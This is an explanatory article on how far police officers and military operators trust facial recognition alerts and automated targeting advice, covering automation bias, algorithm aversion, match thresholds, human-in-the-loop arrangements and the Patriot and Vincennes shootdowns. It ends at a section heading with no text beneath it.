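# Trust and Oversight of AI in Facial Recognition and Weapons

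## What does it mean to trust a machine with an arrest or an attack?

Police forces use facial recognition software to identify people, and armed forces use software that proposes targets or, in some weapons, selects and attacks them. Often a person decides whether to act on the software's output, as when an officer decides whether to stop someone or an operator decides whether to approve a strike. Much of the vocabulary for describing these decisions comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories.

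Two invented cases will serve to introduce it. A police officer is on duty in a shopping street where her force is running live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time and compares their faces with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Her phone buzzes with an alert. It shows a man who has just walked past the camera beside a custody photograph of a robbery suspect, with a similarity score of 0.66. Her force has set the match threshold, the score above which the system reports two faces as a possible match, at 0.64. If the two pictures show different men, this is a false alert. To her eye the jaw looks right and the ears do not, and the man is thirty metres from a railway station. (With only a CCTV still of the robbery to go on, a colleague could have searched it against a database of known faces, which is retrospective facial recognition.)

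In the second case, an operator at a military headquarters is watching drone video of a farm. His software has drawn a box around a lorry under some trees, labelled the lorry a rocket launcher and recommended a strike. He can accept or reject the recommendation, and two more are waiting. This software is a decision-support system, which recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

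### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the officer stops the man. The stop alone does not show that she trusted the system. She may have a low opinion of the software and have stopped him because her sergeant expects officers to follow up every alert.

The most useful definition for this purpose separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does with the output, whether that is following, checking or ignoring it. Beliefs about what the system can do shape the person's trust, which in turn shapes what they intend to do, but they can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because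 they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of explainable AI, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system, such as competence or reliability. An officer's facial recognition software has some error rate on a given street at a given hour, whether or not she knows what it is.

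The word "vulnerability" does not fit these two cases well. Some of Lee and See's examples involve pilots and ships' crews, who travel in the machine they trust. The officer who makes a mistaken arrest risks a complaint, but the man could spend a night in a cell. The operator may be hundreds of kilometres from the lorry. The officer and the operator both have something to lose, but people who never chose to trust the system would suffer most from a mistake.

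The standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. The word implies no malice. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the automation's potential benefits.

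Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the target event is. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so some of the responsibility lies with people who never operate the system.

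### Calibrated trust and the four outcomes

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how dependable the system is in the conditions at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which may lead to disuse.

Even if the officer's trust is right on average, it can still have poor *resolution*, meaning that large differences in the system's capability produce only small differences in her trust. For example, she might give a match from a sharp frontal image only slightly more credence than one from a blurred profile, although the system performs far better on the first. Lee and See also ask for *specificity*. The operator's software might recognise launchers well and command vehicles badly, or work well in summer and badly after snowfall, and his trust should follow those differences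 rather than stay the same for the whole product.

Calibration describes an attitude across many situations. A single decision to follow or reject advice falls into one of four cells, shown here with the officer's choices.

| | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Correct reliance: she stops the wanted man | Under-reliance, the algorithm aversion cell: she lets the wanted man go |
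| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance, the automation bias cell: she stops a stranger | Correct override: she leaves the stranger alone |

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice that is at least as good as the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave the name to forecasters' habit of choosing a human over a more accurate statistical algorithm. Because the term describes a pattern, one rejected match does not prove aversion. The officer may have had a good reason that happened to mislead her.

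Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert. People treat the system's silence as advice that nothing needs attention. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both kinds of error with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that announced events on the gauges and map, and the others watched unaided. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of those six instructions, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid could be wrong.

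The aided group still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the unaided group, so the aid was worth having even though it introduced new errors. When Skitka asked students how often the aid had notified them of events, they estimated about 81%, but the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid while over-relying on it, which is hard to describe without separate words for attitude and behaviour.

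A recent experiment measured how often people followed and rejected AI advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people used-car listings with an AI verdict on whether the price was reasonable. They chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants followed right advice in 54.2% of all decisions and rejected it in 20.8%. They followed wrong advice in 15.3% and rejected it in 9.7%. About 64% of their decisions were therefore correct, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every verdict.

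The comparison doesn't show that people should simply obey the AI, because it counts every error as equal. That may be reasonable for car prices, but stopping a stranger and missing a robber harm different people in different ways, and a police force may reasonably accept more of one to have less of the other. People can also follow an AI more often without judging its advice any better. Some participants saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. They followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). They relied on the AI more but were no better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) records that researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean being able to tell good advice from bad and acting on that judgement.

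All such figures can mistake agreement for reliance. An officer who already thought she recognised the man would have stopped him without the alert. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts a case as reliance only where the person's first, unaided judgement differed from the advice. Mishra and colleagues' participants saw the listing and the verdict together, so some of those who seemed to follow the verdict probably just agreed with it.

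### From an image to an alert

Both invented cases began when a classifier's score crossed a threshold. A classifier is software that assigns inputs to categories, in these cases "match" or "no match", and "launcher" or "not a launcher". Facial recognition software first converts each face image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. A second program compares two templates and, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains, produces a single number for how similar the faces are. The system then checks that number against the threshold. A search of a large database repeats the comparison in some form across many stored faces and returns a list of the most likely identities with their scores, which many systems cut off at the threshold. Software that labels vehicles in drone video typically works in a similar way, but its score measures how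 well an image fits a category rather than how similar two faces are.

The score measures similarity, so 0.66 does not mean a 66% chance that the man is the suspect. Different products also use different scales.

No threshold removes all errors, because the software scores some pairs of strangers as more alike than two pictures of the same person. Suppose five people walk past the officer's camera. Two are on the watchlist and score 0.71 and 0.58. Three are not, and their highest scores against anyone on the list are 0.61, 0.49 and 0.40. With the threshold at 0.64, the system correctly flags one wanted person and misses the other. Lowering it to 0.55 catches both but also flags the stranger at 0.61, as would any threshold low enough to catch the person at 0.58. Only a better algorithm or a better image could separate the wanted people's scores from the strangers'.

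*A Tale of Two Errors*, by a researcher at NIST, the US standards institute that tests biometric software, describes how evaluators measure this trade-off. They run millions of comparisons, separate the scores for same-person pairs from those for different-person pairs, and calculate both error rates at each possible threshold. The best threshold depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner spends a few seconds typing a passcode. In a search for a suspect, a missed match leaves a criminal unidentified, while a false match wrongly identifies an innocent person.

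Small changes to the match threshold can matter. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of one police product, found no false alerts at thresholds of 61 and above on that product's scale. At 50, with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the false alert rate for the worst-affected demographic group exceeded one in 1,000. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for British forces, warns users against focusing so much on recognising more people that they can't manage the false alerts. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that British police can lower the threshold without judicial oversight. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether a missed match or a false alert is the worse error, before any officer looks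 at a phone.

### In, on and out of the loop

The operator at the headquarters is "in the loop" because the system only makes a recommendation, and nobody attacks the lorry until he approves. If he were "on the loop", the system would act unless he stopped it. It might announce that it will strike in ten seconds and give him a button to cancel. If the human is "out of the loop", the system acts with nobody in a position to intervene.

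In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing, whether through distraction, doubt or lack of time. The lorry is spared if the person is in the loop, but the weapon destroys it if the person is only on the loop. A weapon that needs no further human action to attack is autonomous, whether it has a supervisor on the loop who can cancel the attack or no supervisor at all.

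Cars offer a parallel. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the industry's scale from level 0, with no automation, to levels 4 and 5, which never require a human to intervene. At the lower levels, the human is officially driving throughout. Yet investigators of the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A system can be designed to keep a person in the loop without ensuring that the person pays attention or understands what it is doing. In negotiations over autonomous weapons, states use the term "meaningful human control" to debate this question of attention and understanding.

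### Why experience teaches so little

People usually learn how far to trust a tool, such as a spam filter, by using it and seeing how things turn out. Trial and error is not acceptable for arrests and attacks, because each mistake can do serious harm. A wrongly arrested person can be released but cannot get back the hours or months spent in custody, and a strike cannot be undone. Experience may also teach an officer little about how often the tool is wrong. Errors are rare relative to the number of faces a camera scans, so one officer may see too few to estimate the rate, though they can still make up a large share of the alerts if few passers-by are on the watchlist.

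The officer and the operator may not find out whether they made a mistake. If the officer lets the man walk into the station, she will probably never learn whether he was the suspect. If the operator rejects the recommendation, the vehicle drives away and he still doesn't know whether it was a lorry or a launcher. If he accepts it, the explosion may destroy the evidence. Mistakes are easiest to identify after an arrest, because fingerprints or documents can establish who someone is, but that information may not get past the custody desk.

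Practice may not teach people how far to trust an AI if they never learn which of its predictions were correct. In an experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 people in Britain judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions without being told which were right. Their trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. The result is suggestive at most, because 15 cases is a short run and there was no comparison group that received the answers. Evidence of error is also not enough if an organisation discounts it. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system, not an AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the system was in error.

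Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Calibration presupposes that someone can eventually determine whether the advice was correct, and they argue that researchers have extended the idea to fields where this is often impossible, including law enforcement. Their argument is conceptual and presents no new data, but it identifies a real limit of the table above. Whether the man is the suspect and whether the lorry is a launcher are questions of fact. Whether to strike the launcher when a family is in the farmhouse forty metres away is a judgement about law and acceptable harm, and no later discovery will place it in the "right" or "wrong" row. A system that offers the operator one recommendation to accept or reject treats these two kinds of question as the same.

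## How do people decide how much to rely on an automated system?

A police officer receives a facial recognition alert on her phone. She has a score, two photographs and a few seconds to decide what to do. Nobody has told her the system's error rate for that street, so her readiness to act depends on how earlier alerts turned out, what her trainers told her, what her colleagues say about the software and how much she trusts her own ability to recognize faces.

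### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has served the user's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. An officer who checks facial recognition alerts draws on performance if she remembers that the last four alerts she followed up were right, and on process if she knows that a blurred image makes the match score less dependable. She draws on purpose if she doubts the system on a crowded street because its supplier designed it for passport gates, where people stand still and face the camera.

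People also infer one of these from another. After a month of correct labels, an operator may conclude that his software recognises launchers by their shape, as he does, when it is responding to the trees that crews tend to park them under. The software may then mislabel a lorry parked under the same trees. Lee and See argue that trust can be stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one, though much of their evidence comes from studies of trust between people. They also cite Zuboff's 1988 study, in which operators adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on an understanding of how the technology worked, and finally on faith.

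People seem to judge an automated system more by the performance they observe than by most of what they are told about it. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues gave five groups different introductions to the AI and varied which set of 15 predictions each person saw, so some people saw more errors than others. The set of predictions explained substantially more of the variation in people's judgements than the introduction did. Only one introduction reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual cases. It showed people that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

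But people can misjudge a system's accuracy even while reviewing its output. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, kept a simulated system's accuracy constant throughout each experiment. Participants who reviewed its detection of objects in photographs thought it was getting worse, while those who reviewed its sorting of texts by topic thought it was improving. In the photograph task, people who had to correct the system's work by hand rated it less accurate than people who only marked each answer right or wrong.

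People often underestimate imperfect aids, as Skitka's students did. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests this may be due to a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight.

### The person and the setting

Hoff and Bashir (2015) argue that trust depends on a person's disposition, the situation and what the person has learned from experience. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considers this the most detailed framework for how the domain of use might affect trust, and adds that earlier studies had not compared domains within a single experiment. Much of the research described below comes from aviation and medicine, so applying it to policing or weapons targeting involves some guesswork.

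A person's disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and they have little other information. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%). They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say the idea needs further investigation. If they are right, a police force would gain little by picking sceptics to review its alerts.

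People who have never used a system base their trust partly on its reputation and on gossip. People also trust engineers they have never met because they know that engineers must train and follow regulations. Groups also differ in how used they are to automation. In a study that Lee and See cite, pilots, who routinely work with automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on it than people who know almost nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries about a national security task and found slight algorithm aversion among those with the least background in AI. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

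Reliance also depends on how people rate their own ability. An officer who thinks she is good at recognizing faces may reject a correct match that a less confident colleague would accept. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that high self-confidence can lead people to dismiss automated advice unfairly. The same evidence shows that people often blame themselves when a poorly performing AI fails, and keep relying on it.

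### How automation bias develops

In his first week, the operator checks every recommendation. Before reading each one, he watches the drone video himself, looks at the map, and asks whether anyone else has reported a launcher nearby. This takes several minutes each time, and he and the software nearly always agree.

Then he also has to answer radio calls and write a report, which compete with the video for his attention. The software requires no action from him until it makes a recommendation, so the automated task is the easiest to neglect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concluded that complacency arises under this kind of load, when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one.

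Next, the operator begins to use the recommendation in place of the evidence. He looks at the box around the vehicle and asks whether anything seems wrong with it, instead of studying the video and forming his own view. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same behavior in clinicians, who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence that would confirm it. They may also hand over responsibility for the decision. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal.

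By the sixth month he checks only the recommendations that look odd. He has a long run of successes to justify this, but the record is now less informative than it seems, because he will probably count a recommendation as a success if he does not check it and nobody reports back on it. Checking less therefore makes the software appear more reliable.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* lists a preference for the least mental effort among the causes of automation bias, along with a belief that machines analyse better than people do. Saving effort is often sensible rather than lazy, because verifying a recommendation that is almost certainly right takes time from other work, and a person who verified everything would get little use out of the aid. Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision where direct observation is impractical.

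*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. In a flight simulation, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

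Later evidence makes it doubtful that giving the operator nothing else to do, as that last result suggests, would solve the problem. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and other fields and found automation bias in people with a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the advice was hard to verify. The two findings are compatible, because it takes little effort to see that a gauge has left its normal range and much more to decide what a shadow on a scan is. The operator's judgement about the lorry is more like reading the scan. Lyell and Coiera associate the bias with mental load in general, which a hard judgement can impose without any competing task. They caution that few of the studies tested statistically whether people with an aid did worse than people without one.

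An experiment on prescribing software supports the same conclusion. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The researchers were surprised that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made a difference. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors. These results fit the wider medical literature. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, found that decision aids mostly improve overall performance and that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce.

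Expertise helps people judge how much to rely on an automated system less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

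| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied to clinical practice because the AI was simulated. The study also did not test how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the effect of the wrong ones.

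### Why a dependable aid is harder to check

Lyell and Coiera report that consistently accurate aids produce more automation bias than aids whose accuracy varies, so a better record can make each remaining error harder to catch. The flight simulation supports part of this claim. Some participants used a routine whose reliability was constantly low, so the experiment is evidence that consistent reliability makes people worse at monitoring, but weaker evidence that high accuracy does so by itself.

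The paradox concerns the operator's chance of catching an error once the aid has made it. Even if that chance falls, the total number of uncaught errors may fall too. Suppose the operator's software is wrong in 200 of every 1,000 cases and he catches half of its errors, so 100 get through. His headquarters then installs a version that is wrong in only 10 of every 1,000 cases. He relaxes and catches only one error in ten, but only nine get through, so the people on the ground are much safer even though he is less attentive.

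But he now stops only one error in every 1,000 cases, whereas he used to stop ten in every 100. He hardly ever prevents a wrong strike, even if his superiors describe him as the safeguard against them.

This matters most when conditions change. If snow cuts the new software's accuracy to 90% and the operator keeps his relaxed habits, nine errors in every 100 cases get through, almost as many as with the old software. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises the same concern about medicine, where a usually reliable system may be given a kind of case that was missing from its training data and still make confident predictions that a busy clinician does not question.

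### When the person and the aid disagree

It can be reasonable for an operator to give up their own opinion and defer to an accurate aid. Suppose a vehicle is either a launcher or a lorry, and the operator alone identifies it correctly 75% of the time and the software 90%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 675 (0.75 × 0.90), only the software is right in 225 (0.25 × 0.90), only the operator is right in 75 (0.75 × 0.10), and both are wrong in the remaining 25. They disagree in 300 cases, and the software is right in 225 of those, or 75%. If the operator knows nothing else about a disagreement, he should follow the software. Doing so every time gives him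 900 correct decisions, compared with 750 if he always trusts himself.

Yet he was right in 75 of the 300 disagreements. If he overrode the software only in those cases, the total would rise to 975, but those cases are hard to identify. Suppose he overrides the software in 60 disagreements. If he chooses them at random, he is right in 15 and wrong in 45, and the total falls to 870. If he is right in 35 and wrong in 25, it rises to 910. The pair beats the software alone only if he is right in more than half of the cases he overrides.

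Feeling certain will not help him do better than accepting every verdict unless he tends to be more certain when he is right. Information that the software lacks might help. He may have heard over the radio that a farmer reported his lorry stuck under those trees, just as the officer may know that the robbery suspect has been in prison since Tuesday. The participants in the used-car experiment had no such advantage, and they did worse than if they had accepted every verdict.

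The calculation changes if the operator and the software tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when smoke or distance makes a vehicle hard for either to identify. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on automated advice for avoiding ship collisions, similarly made the advice wrong more often on harder problems, because its designers thought this highly plausible of real automation. The table keeps the operator's accuracy at 75% and the software's at 90%, and varies only how much their errors overlap.

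| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Operator shares every software error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 675 | 720 | 750 |
| Only the software right | 225 | 180 | 150 |
| Only the operator right | 75 | 30 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| Software right when they disagree | 75% | 86% | 100% |
| Both right when they agree | 96% | 91% | 88% |
| Highest possible total for the pair | 975 | 930 | 900 |

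In the right-hand column, the operator can add nothing because he is wrong whenever the software is. Agreement between them is also less reassuring, since they agree on a wrong answer in 100 of 1,000 cases when their errors are fully shared, compared with 25 when their errors are independent, and nothing alerts anyone to those mistakes. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes, even if that person makes more of them.

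Automation bias can create this overlap where none existed. The figures above assume that the operator makes up his mind before he sees the recommendation. If he sees it first and responds as the inexperienced radiologists did, he would be right in only about 20 of the 100 cases the software gets wrong, instead of 75. The highest possible total for the pair would drop from 975 to about 920, before counting any correct recommendations that he wrongly overrides. Reading mammograms is a different task from watching drone video, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

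A commander who thinks destroying a lorry is far worse than sparing a launcher could order a strike only when the operator and the software both classify the target as a launcher. If each is equally accurate on both kinds of vehicle and their errors are independent, requiring agreement would cut the number of lorries struck from 10 in every 100 with the software alone to two or three. It would also cut the number of launchers struck from 90 in every 100 to 67 or 68. With equal numbers of lorries and launchers, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 82.5%, but wrong strikes would fall by three-quarters. A veto can therefore protect people even when the person holding it is less accurate than the software, but not if that person shares all of the software's errors.

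### Stakes and functions

A person can use the calculation to decide what to do if only accuracy matters. But people want different things from an algorithm depending on the job they are giving it.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion, which they called algorithm appreciation: people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker when people weighed the algorithm against their own judgement, and among those with forecasting expertise. Officers and analysts are closer to these cases, since they have their own views and some training. Horowitz and Kahn, summarising the research on algorithm aversion, write that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. These findings can all be true, since accepting help with an arrest is much riskier than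 accepting help with an estimate.

Stakes alone do not explain which uses of AI people support. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) analysed a survey of 690 American local officials, who rated nine other uses of AI before or after answering questions about self-driving cars and surgery. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was highest for planning for natural disasters (+45%), followed by surveillance of military targets (+38%), surveillance of criminal suspects "through facial recognition software and other means" (+20%) and responding to emergency calls (+18%). More officials opposed than supported using AI in military force (−12%), in choosing and promoting local officials (−25%), in monitoring the general population (−27%) and in deciding prison sentences (−32%).

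Caution did not simply follow the stakes, since using AI to promote a town official was less popular than using it in military force. Horowitz and Kahn note that officials' dislike of AI in their own hiring is unsurprising in a bureaucracy. Much of the remaining pattern fits a distinction between gathering information and deciding how to act on it. Support for military surveillance and military force differs by 50 percentage points, although the first often serves the second. Support for surveillance of suspects and sentencing differs by 52 points. Monitoring the general population is an exception to this pattern because it also only gathers information, though about everyone, including the officials.

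This distinction is hard to apply to a decision-support system. The operator's software began by finding vehicles in video, which most of these officials would probably have called surveillance, and ended by recommending a strike. The survey had no question about the point between the two at which they would stop supporting the system.

Supporting a use of a technology is also different from being willing to rely on it. Among the officials, 39% supported self-driving cars more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, and only 10% were more willing to ride than supportive. An official may favour using facial recognition to catch robbers without ever expecting to be subject to it.

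Concern about bias in algorithms predicted lower support for all nine uses, and a preference for privacy over information-gathering did so for every use except disaster planning. Experience with AI predicted support less consistently. The paper's abstract lists facial recognition among the uses that officials with more experience were more likely to approve, but its regression table shows no significant relationship for that use or for military force. The officials answered in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion in 2026. They also come only from American local government officials, whose average age was between 55 and 60.

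## Do soldiers trust automated targeting advice too much or too little?

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US F/A-18, killing three people. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300. Kahn and colleagues compare the two cases in a 2024 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They write that the Army had organised its Patriot crews to favour the machine's decisions and the Navy had organised its crews to favour human ones, and that crews under both arrangements fired on aircraft that posed no threat.

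Incidents like these show how people can come to rely on a targeting system too much or too little, but not how often they do. Several recent experiments have tried to measure that in members of the public, officer cadets and serving military personnel. The experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar follows each object it detects as a "track". In manual mode, the operator identifies the track from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In automatic identification mode, the software uses the same information to label the track as a friend, an unknown or an enemy.

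Two more modes control firing. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but a person must order each launch, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires at any track that meets set criteria unless a person halts it, so the operator is on the loop. Both modes use the same console and radar.

In 2003 the Patriot system misclassified both aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in identification friend or foe (IFF), which should have distinguished a friendly aircraft from an incoming missile. An operator who doubted the label could recheck the track's speed, location, emissions and IFF response, but the software had already used those readings. If a friendly aircraft's reply never reached the battery, the operator was likely to make the same error as the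 software.

The operators also had little time. Army guidance from 2002 warned that once the system classified a target as a ballistic missile, they would have very little time to decide whether to engage it. The same guidance made automatic engagement the default. The 2003 incidents included a third, in which a Patriot battery was itself mistaken for an enemy missile site. Despite the automatic default, the system was only in semi-automatic mode in some of these incidents, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track.

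In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that a chain of human and machine failures had led to the shootdowns. It said the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. Critics also blamed Army training, which they said emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Kahn and colleagues add that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

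The incidents are a standard example of automation bias, but an operator who quickly confirmed the software's label was doing roughly what Army doctrine and training had prepared them to do. The term can obscure this by making the problem sound like a weakness in the operators' thinking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if standard procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who set the procedures rather than with a biased operator. A more sceptical operator might have stopped one of these launches, but the Army would still have been training the others to accept the system's labels.

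### What Aegis showed the crew of the *Vincennes*

Like Patriot, the Navy's Aegis air defence system can identify tracks and launch missiles without human input, but the Navy uses it differently. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

When Flight 655 took off, the *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian vessels. Intelligence had suggested an attack was likely that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and reported it was descending, although the data in Aegis showed it was climbing.

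Later accounts differ on how clearly the system contradicted the crew. Kahn and colleagues write in the CSET brief that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Kahn and colleagues cite that brief in the 2026 paper for a stronger claim, that the crew rejected a correct identification.

Even the earlier wording probably overstates what the system did. According to the brief's own description, Aegis assigns an identity to a track automatically only if the crew has turned on a setting for it. Otherwise the sailors assign one themselves. A climbing aircraft is not necessarily an airliner, although the climb should cast doubt on a report that the aircraft is diving towards the ship. It is safer to say that Aegis held data that contradicted the crew's belief than that it told them the aircraft was civilian.

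The *Vincennes* is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion, because the crew may not have knowingly dismissed a correct identification. If they did, they trusted Aegis too little, and the Navy would need to persuade crews to give it more weight. If they instead misread the data or never noticed it, their trust in Aegis may have had little to do with the mistake, and clearer displays or fewer simultaneous demands on the crew might have helped more.

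The evidence that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical of automation is also problematic. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual which warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It also shows that a crew can distrust its equipment and still be quick to fire. The manual tells trainees that if an aircraft does not give the correct IFF response and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

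The two cases show that a person can confirm a machine's mistake, or make a fatal mistake while the machine has the correct data. They cannot show whether the Army's policy or the Navy's is safer, because the comparison does not include how many aircraft each service's crews identified correctly or how many wrong attacks they stopped. The services may also face different threats and have different amounts of time to respond.

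### An aircraft identification test

An experiment can measure these mistakes because the researchers know which answer is right. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants a simplified version of the task that the Patriot and Aegis crews got wrong. Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

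Participants first did five practice rounds without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten more, five easier and five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an aid and chose whether to keep or change their answer. In the rest, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

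The experimenters described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it either had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions or was still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was right. Because participants answered before they saw the advice, changing their answer afterwards was evidence of reliance.

The 9,000 adults who took this test in 2022 showed the shift described earlier, from slight aversion to automation bias as background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this from research on beginners' overconfidence. They theorized that people with no background in a technology may fear it, while people with a little think they understand it but don't yet know its limits.

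The study's index of AI "background" mostly measured exposure. What people had heard and read about AI counted for 40% of the index, their experience with using AI or with programming for another 40%, and factual knowledge for only 20%. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study is therefore better evidence about people who have heard of AI and used it than about people who know how it works.

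Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military in this test. They wrote that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there was no reason to assume such personnel would perform differently from anyone else. Three years later, the West Point study tested that assumption.

### Cadets compared with civilians

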